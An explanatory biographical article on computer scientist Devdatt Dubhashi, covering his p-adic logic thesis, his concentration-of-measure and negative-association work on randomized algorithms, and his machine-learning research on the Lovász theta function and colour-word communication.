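# Devdatt Dubhashi: his work on algorithms and machine learning, and his writing on AI risk

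## Who is Devdatt Dubhashi, and how did he come to Chalmers?

Devdatt Dubhashi is a professor of computer science at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Computer scientists mostly know him from a textbook, *Concentration of Measure for the Analysis of Randomized Algorithms* (2009), which he wrote with Alessandro Panconesi of Sapienza University of Rome. A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices at random, so its running time or output varies from run to run. The book collects methods for proving that the variation is usually small.

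Readers who follow the debate about AI risk are more likely to know Dubhashi from *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real*, a three-page article in the February 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. He and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin argued there that job losses from AI are a real danger and that superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in almost every intellectual task, is a remote one. By then Dubhashi worked largely in machine learning, which means building programs by fitting their behaviour to data or experience instead of writing it by hand.

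He started a long way from either subject. His doctorate was in mathematical logic, on the border with number theory.

### Delhi and Cornell

Dubhashi was born in New Delhi in 1965, according to *Algorithms for Inferring Linguistic Phylogenies*, a page from the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), which hosted him in 2015. The only source for his first degree is a business directory, The Org. Its page *Devdatt Dubhashi* lists computer science studies at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi from 1982 to 1986 and at Cornell University in the United States from 1986 to 1992. These dates fit his age, and the 1992 end date at Cornell agrees with the academic records.

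The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Devdatt Padmakar Dubhashi lists a 1992 doctorate from Cornell, with a thesis titled *Algorithmic Investigations in P-Adic Fields* and the theoretical computer scientist Dexter Kozen as adviser. Kozen had already worked on the corresponding problem for the real numbers in a 1986 paper with Michael Ben-Or and John Reif on the complexity of elementary algebra. Dubhashi later thanked him for "initiating my interest in the p-adics". Panconesi, Dubhashi's future co-author, also has a Cornell doctorate.

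Dubhashi published another logic paper the same year, "On Decidable Varieties of Heyting Algebras" in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, according to his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Heyting algebras do for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, what the algebra of true and false does for ordinary logic. Like his thesis, the paper concerns decidability. A branch of mathematics is decidable if a mechanical procedure can determine whether each statement in its language is true. In the thesis, Dubhashi also asked how long the procedure takes.

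### The thesis: numbers measured by divisibility

A year after his thesis, Dubhashi's tutorial survey *Quantifier Elimination in p-adic Fields* (1993) explained the subject to other computer scientists. The survey begins with an unusual way of measuring numbers.

For a prime number p, such as 5, the more divisible a number is by p, the smaller its p-adic size. If a number is 5ⁿ times a fraction with no factor of 5 in its top or bottom, its 5-adic size is 5⁻ⁿ. So 50, which is 2 × 5², has size 1/25, while 7 has size 1 and 1/5 has size 5. Two numbers are close when their difference is small in this sense, so 1 and 626 are only 1/625 apart.

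The ordinary fractions have gaps. For example, the sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approaches the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. Filling all such gaps produces the real numbers, and doing the same with 5-adic distance instead of ordinary distance produces the 5-adic numbers. The sum 4 + 4·5 + 4·25 + … grows without bound in the reals but equals −1 in the 5-adics, because the total after k terms is 5ᵏ − 1, whose 5-adic distance from −1 is 5⁻ᵏ. The p-adic numbers are not an arbitrary invention, because Alexander Ostrowski proved that ordinary distance and the p-adic distances, one for each prime, are essentially the only ones the fractions admit.

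Quantifier elimination is the other half of the subject. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is a number x such that" or "for every number x". Eliminating it means replacing the statement with a direct test on the remaining letters. Over the real numbers, "x² + bx + c = 0 has a solution" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which can be checked without searching through infinitely many values of x. A procedure that can do this for every statement can remove the quantifiers one at a time until it leaves only a checkable claim about particular numbers. Alfred Tarski found such a procedure for the reals.

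The p-adic numbers have no useful notion of "greater than or equal to zero", so the test above makes no sense there. But completing the square turns the equation into (2x + b)² = b² − 4c, so a solution exists exactly when b² − 4c is a square. For real numbers, this is equivalent to the test above, because a real number is a square exactly when it is not negative. For p-adic numbers, we can still test whether b² − 4c is a square.

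In 1976 the logician Angus Macintyre added a predicate Pₙ to the language for each n from 2 upwards, where Pₙ(z) means that z is the nth power of some number in the field. The p-adic version of the school test is then P₂(b² − 4c).

The check for a given number is finite, although this can look like cheating because the definition of P₂ contains a hidden "there is a number". A nonzero fraction is a square in the 5-adics if it has an even number of factors of 5 and what is left after removing them has remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5; otherwise it is not. For x² + 1 = 0, b² − 4c is −4, which has no factor of 5 and has remainder 1, so the equation has a 5-adic solution, although it has no real one. For x² + x − 1 = 0, b² − 4c is 5, which has a single factor of 5, so the equation has no 5-adic solution, although it has two real ones.

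Looking at a remainder is enough because of Hensel's lemma, which Dubhashi calls the key technical tool for handling the p-adics. Under a mild condition, the lemma turns a solution that is right up to a multiple of 5 into an exact one. For x² + 1 = 0, we can start with 2, where 2² + 1 = 5, then improve it to 7, where 7² + 1 = 50, and then to 57, where 57² + 1 = 3250. The errors have 5-adic sizes 1/5, 1/25 and 1/125, and the sequence converges to a 5-adic square root of −1.

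Macintyre needed a predicate for every n because squares alone do not suffice for p-adic statements in general. For each n, the nth powers divide the nonzero p-adic numbers into finitely many classes. Squares divide the nonzero reals into two classes, the positive and the negative numbers, and the nonzero 5-adics into four, represented by 1, 2, 5 and 10. Two propositions that Dubhashi carried over from his thesis justify treating these classes as p-adic signs. According to one, if a p-adic polynomial is not zero at a point, its values stay in the same class throughout a small enough neighbourhood of that point, just as a real polynomial keeps the same sign.

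Macintyre's language also did away with an older awkwardness. Logicians had been using two kinds of variable, one for the numbers and one for their sizes, with a special predicate to get from one to the other. Powers make the second kind unnecessary. When p is odd, b is no larger than a in p-adic size exactly when a² + pb² is a square. (If b is no larger, the a² term dominates and Hensel's lemma supplies the root; otherwise the sum has an odd number of factors of p and cannot be a square.)

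### What the procedure costs

By 1992, mathematicians had long known that the p-adic numbers are decidable. James Ax and Simon Kochen proved it in 1965, as did Yuri Ershov independently, but their proofs showed only that a decision procedure exists. Paul Cohen gave the first effective procedure in 1969. Macintyre's proof of quantifier elimination again showed only that a procedure exists. Volker Weispfenning then supplied an explicit one, and Jan Denef reached one by a more geometric route. Dubhashi's contribution, as he describes it, was an algorithmic version of Denef's construction and an analysis of its computational complexity.

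Denef divides the space of possible values of the variables into finitely many cells, chosen so that each polynomial in the statement stays in a fixed class of nth powers within a cell. "There is an x such that…" then becomes "at least one of these cells contains a suitable x", which is a finite list of conditions on the other variables. The procedure repeats this step for the next variable, and so on.

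The number of cells limits this method. Dubhashi's bound on it is doubly exponential, so it grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) as the statement gets longer. That is 256 when n is 3, 65,536 when n is 4 and more than four billion when n is 5. An idealized machine that can split into parallel branches at every step can process the cells in exponential time. An ordinary computer needs exponential memory or doubly exponential time to decide whether a statement is true by this method. Writing out the equivalent statement without quantifiers also takes doubly exponential time.

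In the worst case, no method of elimination can do much better. The proof uses a family of formulas from Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin. The nth formula is short, yet it picks out exactly the whole numbers from 0 to 2^(2ⁿ) − 1. Dubhashi combines this formula with a lemma of Weispfenning's to conclude that any equivalent formula without quantifiers must have length at least 2^(2ⁿ), so writing down the answer alone takes doubly exponential space. The formulas use only 0, 1 and addition, so the difficulty arises even without multiplication and has little to do with the oddities of p-adic size.

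Dubhashi describes his decision procedure as one for the full theory, but he states the theorems that give the upper bounds for "linear sentences", roughly those in which the unknowns appear only to the first power. A corollary soon afterwards omits this restriction. It is safer to read the upper bounds as covering only linear sentences, and the lower bound does not depend on that reading.

### Saarbrücken, Aarhus and Delhi again

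The survey is dated November 1993 and gives the address of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany. Dubhashi had gone there as a postdoctoral fellow some time after finishing his thesis in August 1992, and he thanked the director, Kurt Mehlhorn, for the institute's "wonderful atmosphere of academic freedom". He seems to have used that freedom to change subjects. The journal version of the survey, also from 1993, is the last p-adic title that dblp lists for him. That same year he published a paper on searching and sorting with Mehlhorn, Desh Ranjan and Christian Thiel, and its title already includes "randomised algorithms".

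By August 1994, within two years of his thesis in logic, Dubhashi was in Saarbrücken and had taken up the subject of his later book. In *Some Correlation Inequalities for Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms*, Dubhashi and Ranjan (1994) studied how, when balls are thrown at random into a row of bins, the number in one bin depends on the numbers in the others. He remained interested in the problem for years.

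In September 1995, Dubhashi returned to balls and bins in a technical report, *Simple Proofs of Occupancy Tail Bounds* (Dubhashi, 1995). Its title page gives his address as BRICS (Basic Research in Computer Science), a centre of the Danish National Research Foundation at the University of Aarhus in Denmark. The Org lists his rank at Aarhus as research assistant professor.

He then went home for a time. By August 1998, the date of Dubhashi and Ranjan's *On Positive Influence and Negative Dependence*, he was in the computer science department at IIT Delhi. A second report, *Talagrand's Inequality and Locality in Distributed Computing*, followed that October, with a note that he had done part of the work at BRICS. He therefore moved to Delhi sometime between the autumn of 1995 and the summer of 1998. The Org omits the Delhi post, but the author note in his textbook with Panconesi includes it.

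He kept up his ties to Denmark and taught a short course in Aarhus in 1999. The course programme, BRICS's *Randomization and Approximation Algorithms in Combinatorial Optimization* (1999), lists him as a visitor from 17 May to 7 July and still gives IIT Delhi as his home institution.

### Chalmers

Dubhashi then moved to Sweden, in October 1999 according to The Org. No university source confirms the month, but it fits well with a summer in Aarhus on leave from Delhi.

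None of the available biographies gives the year he became a full professor. The Org lists him as a professor from 1999 onwards, which may have been his rank on arrival or may only reflect the use of one title for his whole stay. The author note in the 2009 textbook calls him "Professor", so he held the title by then. Chalmers' *Devdatt Dubhashi*, the university's list of his publications and projects, now gives his title as "Full Professor" without a date.

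From 1 September to 31 October 2015, he was a fellow at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study. He belonged to a group of scholars working on linguistic phylogenies, the family trees that show how languages descend from common ancestors, and he proposed to lead the work on algorithms. His research group had used statistical models of DNA sequences to detect genes that had passed between species rather than from parent to offspring, and he thought the same models might help him study horizontal transfer between languages.

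He also proposed inferring a tree in two steps, first finding its shape and then the lengths of its branches. He expected some versions of the problem to be easier if there were limits on how fast a language may change. According to NIAS, he hoped existing approximation algorithms might have guarantees on their running time or error for those versions.

His division at Chalmers has changed its name as the field has changed. The university's project list places him in Computing Science for projects that began up to 2017, Data Science for those that began between 2018 and 2020, and Data Science and AI from 2022. He is still in Data Science and AI, which is part of the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. Chalmers runs the department jointly with the University of Gothenburg, whose page *Devdatt Dubhashi* also lists him as a professor in the division. He has held posts at AI companies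 while a professor, and Chalmers lists him on a research project that runs until 2030.

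## What did he contribute to the study of randomized algorithms?

Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, picks an item at random, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorts each part the same way. On a million items it makes about 25 million comparisons on average, but about 500 billion if every pick is as unlucky as possible. Knowing only the average, we can't guarantee much about how rare bad runs are. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches ten times its average at most one time in ten, and the average alone allows no better guarantee.

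Dubhashi worked on much stronger guarantees, especially for algorithms whose random parts affect one another. He mainly showed computer scientists which inequalities still hold for such algorithms, and how to prove this with little calculation. Others had invented most of the inequalities he used.

### A thousand coin flips

Dubhashi and Panconesi open their book with coin tossing. Nobody can predict one toss, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will very likely be close to 500. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many random choices to stay close to its average.

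How likely are 600 heads or more? Markov's inequality gives at most 83%. Chebyshev's inequality, which also uses the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), gives at most 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality does far better. If X is the sum of n independent random variables, each between 0 and 1, and E[X] is its average, then

P(X − E[X] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

With n = 1,000 and t = 100, the right-hand side is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. The exact chance is about 0.14 in a billion. Computer scientists call this inequality and its close relatives the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound.

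The proof applies Markov's inequality to a product instead of a sum. The product starts at 1, and each head multiplies it by e^0.2 (about 1.221) and each tail by e^(−0.2) (about 0.819). The average factor is about 1.02007. Because the flips are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is 1.02007 to the power 1,000, or about 425 million. But 600 heads and 400 tails give a product of e^40, about 235 quadrillion, and more heads make it larger. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the product gets that large is at most 425 million divided by 235 quadrillion, or 1.8 in a billion. Hoeffding's formula gives a slightly larger bound.

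For any positive λ, P(X ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(λX)]/exp(λm), and the λ that minimizes the right-hand side gives the best bound. Independence is needed only to write E[exp(λX)] as the product of the separate averages E[exp(λXᵢ)].

The random quantities inside an algorithm usually interact, and Dubhashi and Panconesi write that for them "independence is the exception rather than the rule". They also point out that the classical limit theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, often without giving a rate of convergence, while someone analysing an algorithm needs a number for a finite n.

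### Balls, bins and negative association

Suppose 1,000 jobs are each sent to one of 1,000 servers at random, and we want to know how many servers stay idle. Mathematicians describe this as throwing balls into bins. A given bin stays empty with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, so about 368 bins are empty on average. Like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, the number of empty bins is a sum of variables, each 1 if its bin is empty and 0 otherwise. But these variables are not independent, because if one bin is empty, all the balls landed in the others, which are then a little less likely to be empty.

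In *Balls and Bins* (1996), Dubhashi and Ranjan showed that the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound still holds here. The chance of 100 more empty bins than the average is again at most e^(−20). The paper began as a BRICS report and appeared in *Random Structures & Algorithms* in 1998.

The property behind the result is negative association, which Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, had introduced in statistics. Take any two groups of the variables with no member in common. Let f be a function of the first group and g a function of the second, both of which never decrease when a variable increases. The variables are negatively associated if, for every such choice,

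E[f·g] ≤ E[f]·E[g].

So if f measures how high the values in one group are and g does the same for the other group, f and g do not tend to be high together. Independent variables satisfy the condition with equality.

To get the product that the proof needs, let g be exp(λXₙ) and let f be the product of all the other factors exp(λXᵢ). Both increase with their variables, so the average of the whole product is at most E[f]·E[g]. Splitting off the remaining factors one at a time in the same way gives

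E[exp(λΣXᵢ)] ≤ ΠE[exp(λXᵢ)],

where Σ stands for a sum and Π for a product. Independence gives an equals sign here, but an upper bound needs only "at most". The rest of the proof goes through unchanged.

This happens even with two balls thrown at random into two bins. Half the time each bin gets a ball, and otherwise exactly one bin is empty. If we start with 1 and double it for each empty bin, the average result is 1.5. Each bin is empty a quarter of the time, so its own average factor is 1.25. If the bins were independent, the average result would be the product of the two factors, 1.5625. The dependence makes the average smaller, which helps.

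Dubhashi and Ranjan still have to prove that the bins are negatively associated. They use an argument they call "calculation-free", which avoids the painful work of starting from the joint distribution of all the counts. They start with a single ball and give each bin a variable that is 1 if the ball lands there and 0 otherwise. Colin McDiarmid, a mathematician who read a draft, supplied a very short proof that these variables are negatively associated. Subtracting constants from f and g does not affect the comparison, so we can assume that both are 0 when all their variables are 0, and hence never negative. The ball cannot land in both groups of bins, so at least one of f and g is always 0. Their product therefore averages 0, while E[f]·E[g] is at least 0.

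Separate balls are independent, and joining independent families of negatively associated variables preserves negative association. Applying increasing functions to disjoint groups of variables also preserves it, so the number of balls in each bin, which is the sum of that bin's variables, is negatively associated with the numbers in the others. The same holds if all the functions are decreasing, so the indicators for empty bins are negatively associated too, since each is a decreasing function of its bin's count. These results hold even if each ball has its own probabilities of landing in the various bins.

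Joag-Dev and Proschan had already proved negative association for identical balls and stated the general case without proof. Dubhashi and Ranjan found the existing proof "a bit cryptic", and in their 1996 paper they gave a short proof of the general case and connected it to algorithms. In the acknowledgements, they thank the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis for asking in disbelief, "Didn't Bernoulli do this already?", which sent them to the older literature. A year earlier, Dubhashi had described his note on empty bins as an advertisement for concepts that were "very useful, but apparently not very well-known".

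Negative association implies that learning that bin 2 has at least five balls cannot make three balls in bin 1 more likely. It does not imply that learning this lowers the chance at least as much as learning that bin 2 has at least four. To address that question, Dubhashi and Ranjan proved that the bins also have a second property, negative regression. The proof was "surprisingly non-trivial" when the balls differ, partly because adding variables together can destroy negative regression. In a companion paper, *Negative Dependence Through the FKG Inequality* (1996), Dubhashi, Priebe and Ranjan gave another way to prove negative association in such problems. They also showed that for two variables with two values each, negative association is the same as ordinary negative correlation.

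### What the result replaced, and who uses it

Other researchers had worked around the dependence with special tricks. One group working on load balancing approximated the bins by independent ones, which weakened its bounds by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of balls. Negative association removes that factor, which is about 130 for 1,000 balls.

Graham Farr had studied a quite different problem, in which each point of a graph (a network of points and links) gets a random colour. For each colour, there is some chance that no link joins two points of that colour. Farr proved that the chance of this holding for every colour at once is at most the product of the separate chances. He wrote that he had found this "surprisingly hard to prove", and his proof took about three pages and used a powerful theorem. Dubhashi and Ranjan proved it in five lines by treating the points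 as balls and the colours as bins.

A more recent use concerns Bloom filters, compact data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program computes several apparently random positions from it and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, the program checks whether all of its positions contain 1. Sometimes they do even though nobody added the item, because adding other items set the same bits to 1.

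Suppose 200,000 items each set five positions to 1 in a Bloom filter of a million bits. On average, about 63.2% of the bits are then 1. The false positive rate is higher than the fifth power of that average, 10.1%, because the fraction of 1s varies from filter to filter, and averaging its fifth power gives more than the fifth power of its average. Burton Bloom's original analysis in 1970 treated the bits as independent, and many later papers repeated it. In 2008 Prosenjit Bose and colleagues pointed out that the bits are dependent and that the fifth-power estimate, which was supposed to be an upper bound, is a lower bound.

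But the positions can be treated as balls and the bits as bins, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the number of 1s. The probability that the fraction of 1s is at least 0.5 percentage points above average is at most e^(−50). Otherwise, the false-positive rate is below 10.5%.

Bao, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021), in *A Separation Logic for Negative Dependence*, turned this style of argument into LINA, a set of formal rules for proving facts about programs that use randomness. They credit Dubhashi and Ranjan with identifying that Chernoff bounds still hold under negative association. A proof in LINA follows the program line by line. In the Bloom filter, each new position is treated as a single ball, and combining it with the bits already set is an increasing operation, so the bits remain negatively associated after every step. LINA uses much the same properties as the 1996 paper, in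 a form precise enough for program verification.

Probabilists have also kept using the paper. *Negative dependence in the balls and bins experiment with applications to order statistics* (2006) extends some of its results to random values sorted by size. In *Balls and Bins*, Schulte-Geers and Waggoner (2022) list its approach among the common ways to bound the number of balls in the fullest bin, although they use a more elementary method themselves.

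### Colouring the links of a network

Empty bins had also come up in work by Panconesi and Aravind Srinivasan on distributed edge colouring, a problem Dubhashi and Ranjan had given as one of their motives in 1994. The task is to colour each link in a network so that links meeting at the same node have different colours. For example, if processors are fetching data from disks and each machine can handle one transfer at a time, the colours represent time slots, so using fewer colours shortens the schedule.

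If the most connected node has Δ links, at least Δ colours are necessary, and Vadim Vizing proved that Δ + 1 are enough. Finding a good colouring is harder in the distributed version, where no central computer has a map of the whole network and each node exchanges messages only with its neighbours, in rounds. The goal is to use few colours and few rounds.

An easy method uses up to 2Δ colours. In every round, each uncoloured link picks a colour at random from those still available to it and keeps it if no neighbouring link picked the same one. Each uncoloured link has at least about a 14% chance of getting a colour in each round, so the whole network very probably finishes in a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of nodes. Panconesi and Srinivasan had reduced the number of colours to about 1.58Δ + log n in a similar number of rounds.

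In *Near-Optimal, Distributed Edge Colouring via the Nibble Method*, Dubhashi, Grable and Panconesi (1996) reduced the number of colours needed for a network with n nodes and maximum degree Δ to (1 + λ)Δ, for any fixed λ above 0, still in O(log n) rounds. This requires Δ to grow slightly faster than log n. With more rounds and a larger Δ, the number of colours beyond Δ can shrink to a vanishing fraction of Δ.

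Their method lets only a small share of the links try a colour in each round. The mathematician Vojtěch Rödl had invented this strategy, called the nibble, for a covering problem. If all links try at once with Δ colours, only about 14% succeed, but if about 10% try, roughly 82% of those succeed because they seldom clash.

For example, let Δ be 1,000. After about 29 such rounds, the busiest node has at most about 100 uncoloured links, and the easy method finishes the job with up to 200 fresh colours. The total is 1,200, compared with up to 2,000 for the easy method alone. (The theorem is about large networks, so these numbers only illustrate the formulas.)

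This calculation follows averages from round to round, and a node that strays far from its average could spoil later rounds. So the proof has to show that the number of uncoloured links at each node, the number of colours left for each link, and a third count connecting the two all stay close to their averages everywhere. In each round, the chance of a large deviation in a single node's uncoloured links is at most 2/n², so the chance that this happens at any of the n nodes is at most 2/n.

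This analysis did not use negative association. Each link's remaining palette depends on the choices of roughly d² other links, where d is the current number of uncoloured links at a node. The standard method of bounded differences accounts for the largest possible effect of each choice. With d² choices, it permits errors about as large as d, which makes it useless for this purpose.

David Grable had just developed a sharper inequality, which works by revealing the choices one at a time. Once we know that a link has tried red, a neighbouring link can affect it only if the neighbour also tries red, which is unlikely. This reduces the possible error to roughly the square root of the palette size times log n.

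The mathematicians Noga Alon and Joel Spencer had suggested that the nibble should work, and Alon told the three that he already had a solution with similar performance. In 2015, Michael Elkin, Seth Pettie and Hsin-Hao Su removed the requirement that Δ grow with the size of the network.

### The book with Panconesi

By the 2000s there were many such inequalities, but computer scientists had to look for them in probability and analysis journals. In their preface, Dubhashi and Panconesi complain that the material is scattered and "rather forbidding" to newcomers from computer science. Much of the difficulty comes from measure theory, the general mathematics of assigning sizes to sets, which probabilists need for continuous and infinite spaces. Dubhashi and Panconesi do without it because an algorithm usually makes finitely many choices from finite lists.

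Suppose we reveal an algorithm's random choices one by one and update the expected final result after each. The sequence of estimates is a martingale, because the next estimate equals the current one on average. Textbooks normally define martingales using nested families of measurable sets, but Dubhashi and Panconesi simplify the definition by using only elementary conditional averages. If each choice can change the result by only a limited amount, the final result is unlikely to be far from the first estimate. The method of bounded differences is based on this fact.

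Chapters 1 to 10, the first part of the book, cover the tools the authors consider essential. They start with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound and its versions for dependent variables, including negative association, and then turn to martingales. The authors apply several methods to the same problems, and the choice of method can greatly change the bound. For 1,000 balls thrown into 1,000 bins, the simple method of bounded differences and negative association both give a bound of e^(−20) on the probability of at least 100 more empty bins than expected. With 3,000 balls, negative association still gives e^(−20), because its bound depends on the number of bins, while the simple method of bounded differences gives only about 1 in 800, because its bound depends on the number of balls.

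Part II, Chapters 11 to 14, covers more recent and more difficult work, above all an inequality that Michel Talagrand published in 1995. The inequality belongs to a geometric approach to concentration. For any set containing at least half of all possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips, fewer than one in a billion of the remaining sequences are more than 100 changes away from the set, so a quantity that changes little with each flip must nearly always be close to its median. Talagrand's inequality uses a subtler notion of distance than the number of changes. The authors state it in a simpler form than usual and derive it by two methods from information theory.

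Srinivasan reviewed Dubhashi and Panconesi's book in the March 2010 issue of *SIGACT News*, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists, and disclosed that he had written papers with both authors. He praised their "superb job" of unifying the methods in basic combinatorial language, and recommended the book to students and practitioners well beyond computer science. He admitted that he was "still digesting" the last chapter. In *Mathematical Reviews*, Yannis Stamatiou judged the book suitable for both beginners and experienced researchers. The book also reached neighbouring fields. *Concentration Inequalities* (Rao, 2016), lecture notes for a summer school on information theory, lists it beside standard works by Michel Ledoux and by Stéphane Boucheron, Gábor Lugosi and Pascal Massart.

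Srinivasan also had complaints. He wanted a warm-up section on Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities and their limits, to show readers how much the later bounds improve on them. He also wanted coverage of the Lovász Local Lemma, another important probabilistic tool. He found typographical errors and two wrong minus signs in formulas.

He also asked whether the functions in the section on negative dependence should be restricted to non-negative ones. The definition of negative association does not need this restriction, but a lemma in the 1996 paper does. The lemma extends the inequality E[f·g] ≤ E[f]·E[g] to products of any number of non-decreasing functions, one for each variable. For example, if one ball is thrown at random into three bins, the number of balls in each bin minus 1 averages −2/3, so the product of the three averages is −8/27. But one of the three values is always 0, so their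 product averages 0, which is larger than −8/27, and the lemma fails without the restriction. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound still holds, because its proof uses only exponentials, which are always positive.

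## How did he move into machine learning, and what has he done there?

Dubhashi moved into machine learning gradually, mostly through work on biology and the Web. In 2003 he published a paper with Panconesi and Luigi Laura on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the tastes of similar people. Most of his papers at the time were still about algorithms and wireless networks, but in 2005 and 2006 he published three on DNA with Daniel Dalevi.

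One of these, with Malte Hermansson as third author, presents the method for detecting gene transfer that Dubhashi later hoped to adapt to languages. Each species has characteristic patterns of short DNA sequences, known as its genomic signature, so a gene whose patterns don't match may have come from another species. A Markov model represents the signature as the probability of each DNA letter given the few letters before it. With five preceding letters there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contexts, about as many as there are letters in a typical bacterial gene, so most of the probabilities would be estimated from almost no data. A variable-order model uses long contexts only where they improve the predictions.

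The author note in the 2009 textbook lists computational biology and the Web as his newer interests. His 2011 papers on dblp include one on gene activity over time and one on inferring what Web users want from their searches. By 2013 he was publishing almost entirely on learning from data, including text mining and graph kernels, which score how similar two networks are. According to Chalmers University of Technology, he also had a project from 2012 to 2016 on "culturomics", the study of culture through large collections of text. He published papers on automatic summarization and word meanings in 2014 and 2015.

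### The theta function and support vector machines

His main theoretical result from these years connects machine learning to the classic problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is the largest group of points with no links between them. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every graph. In 1979 the mathematician László Lovász introduced a number, theta (ϑ), that is never smaller than the size of this set and that a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

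Theta is defined by giving each point of the graph an arrow of length 1, with the arrows of any two unlinked points perpendicular. Linked points may have arrows at any angle. One more arrow of length 1, called c, is then chosen so that the widest angle between it and any of the others is as small as possible. If d is the cosine of that angle, theta is the smallest value of 1/d² that any choice of arrows allows.

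This bounds the size of the independent sets. If k points have no links between them, their arrows are perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squares of c's dot products with these arrows add up to at most 1, so at least one of the squares is at most 1/k. Therefore 1/d² is at least k.

A support vector machine (SVM) normally separates two groups of data with the widest possible gap. The one-class version takes a single group and finds the flat boundary farthest from the origin that keeps the whole group on one side. For our arrows, this is the same problem as finding c, and the distance is d. The SVM needs only the dot products between the arrows, and a table K of these is called a kernel.

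In 2012 Jethava, Martinsson and colleagues, in *The Lovász ϑ function, SVMs and finding large dense subgraphs*, turned this connection into a formula. Dubhashi and Chiranjib Bhattacharyya were the other two authors. For a graph G,

ϑ(G) = min ω(K), where ω(K) = max (2Σαᵢ − ΣαᵢαⱼKᵢⱼ).

The minimum is over all kernels with 1 on the diagonal and 0 for every unlinked pair. For each kernel, the maximum is over nonnegative weights αᵢ, one for each point, and equals 1/d².

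If a graph has n points and no links, the only possible kernel has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The expression for ω splits into n separate terms of the form 2α − α², each with a maximum of 1, so theta is n. This is the size of the largest independent set, which contains all n points. In a complete graph every pair is linked, so every entry of the kernel can be 1. The expression becomes 2s − s², where s is the total weight, and its maximum is 1. No other kernel gives a lower maximum, because a weight of 1 on a single point already gives 2 − 1 = 1. So theta is 1, again the size of the largest independent set.

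Theta can also fall between whole numbers. A pentagon has five points in a ring, and its largest independent set contains two of them. By symmetry, we can give every linked pair the same entry a, which makes ω equal to 5/(1 + 2a). The largest a that real arrows can produce is about 0.618, so theta is √5, or about 2.24.

Carlos Luz and Alexander Schrijver published a closely related formula in 2006, and Jethava and colleagues call their theorem a restatement of it. Their version has the advantage that the minimization is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimization problem. But such programs are slow to solve for large graphs. The fastest method they cite for theta takes time proportional to n⁵ log n.

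They therefore skipped the minimization and used a single kernel, with the same entry 1/ρ for every linked pair and ρ just large enough for real arrows to exist. Any permitted kernel gives an upper bound on theta, and computing the bound from this one takes a single SVM calculation, in time proportional to n². On the pentagon, the bound happens to be exactly √5.

On a random graph of n points, where each pair is linked with probability one half, the shortcut's answer is usually at most about twice theta. The shortcut gives about 2√n, while theta is usually at least about √n. Jethava and colleagues put the error at about 41%, but they relied on the claim, which they called "well known", that theta is √2·√n for these graphs. Researchers were still working on a sharp value in *Sharp Lovasz-Theta Bounds on Random Graphs* (2026), so a factor of two is the safer figure.

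The method works best on the planted clique problem. Someone takes a random graph of n points, secretly links every pair within a group of k points, and asks us to find the group. Swapping links and non-links turns the group into an independent set. The SVM then gives the group's members larger weights than the other points, so we can find them by taking the k points with the largest weights. If k is 2t√n, the weights inside the group are about t + 1 times those outside. The proof uses Chernoff bounds, which Dubhashi had used in his earlier work, to show that every point has close to the expected number of links.

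In tests on graphs with 30,000 points, the method found the whole group every time when the group had at least about 690 points (t ≥ 2). Each graph took ten minutes, while semidefinite programming was infeasible at that size. The SVM was a new way to solve this problem, but other fast methods already had the same guarantee and running time.

The gain was larger for a second problem, finding a group of points that is densely linked in several graphs at once. With three graphs, an exhaustive search took two hours to find a group of 50 and nine hours for a group of 60, and it failed on a group of 100. The SVM approach took 48, 55 and 138 seconds.

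*Lovasz theta function, SVMs and Finding Dense Subgraphs* (Jethava, Martinsson and colleagues, 2013) extended the results to much sparser random graphs. The next year, Dubhashi and others compared whole graphs by adding up the SVM weights over many small parts of each. The survey *Graph Kernels* (2019) describes this method as a more efficient alternative to a kernel based on theta itself.

### How two networks come to agree on colour words

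Some languages have three basic colour words and others have eleven, but the ways they divide up the colours are far from arbitrary. One explanation is that languages balance simplicity against informativeness, because a smaller vocabulary is easier to learn but less precise. This does not explain how a language reaches a good balance. Dubhashi and his colleagues looked for an answer in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is adjusted to earn more reward.

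In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) set up a game for two small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker receives a colour chip from a standard chart and sends a word, and the listener picks a chip in response. The words have no meaning at the start. Both networks receive a reward of exp(−0.001 × D²), where D is the distance between the two chips in a colour space designed to match human perception. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.90 at distance 10 and 0.08 at distance 50. The speaker can use 50 words but ends up using far fewer, especially when the researchers add noise to the colours.

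They measured efficiency by the listener's remaining uncertainty. If a word leaves 32 equally likely color chips, the uncertainty is log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and if it leaves 8, the uncertainty is 3 bits. More words reduce the uncertainty, so they compared systems with the same number of words. The human data came from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages.

The networks' systems were about as efficient as the human ones and much more efficient than random divisions of the chart, but they only partly resembled human systems. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance, two human languages with six colour words scored 0.53 on average, while a human language and an artificial one scored 0.28. A clustering algorithm that grouped similar colours, without any communication, matched the human maps more closely, scoring 0.40. The networks also failed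 to reproduce the order in which human languages tend to add colour words.

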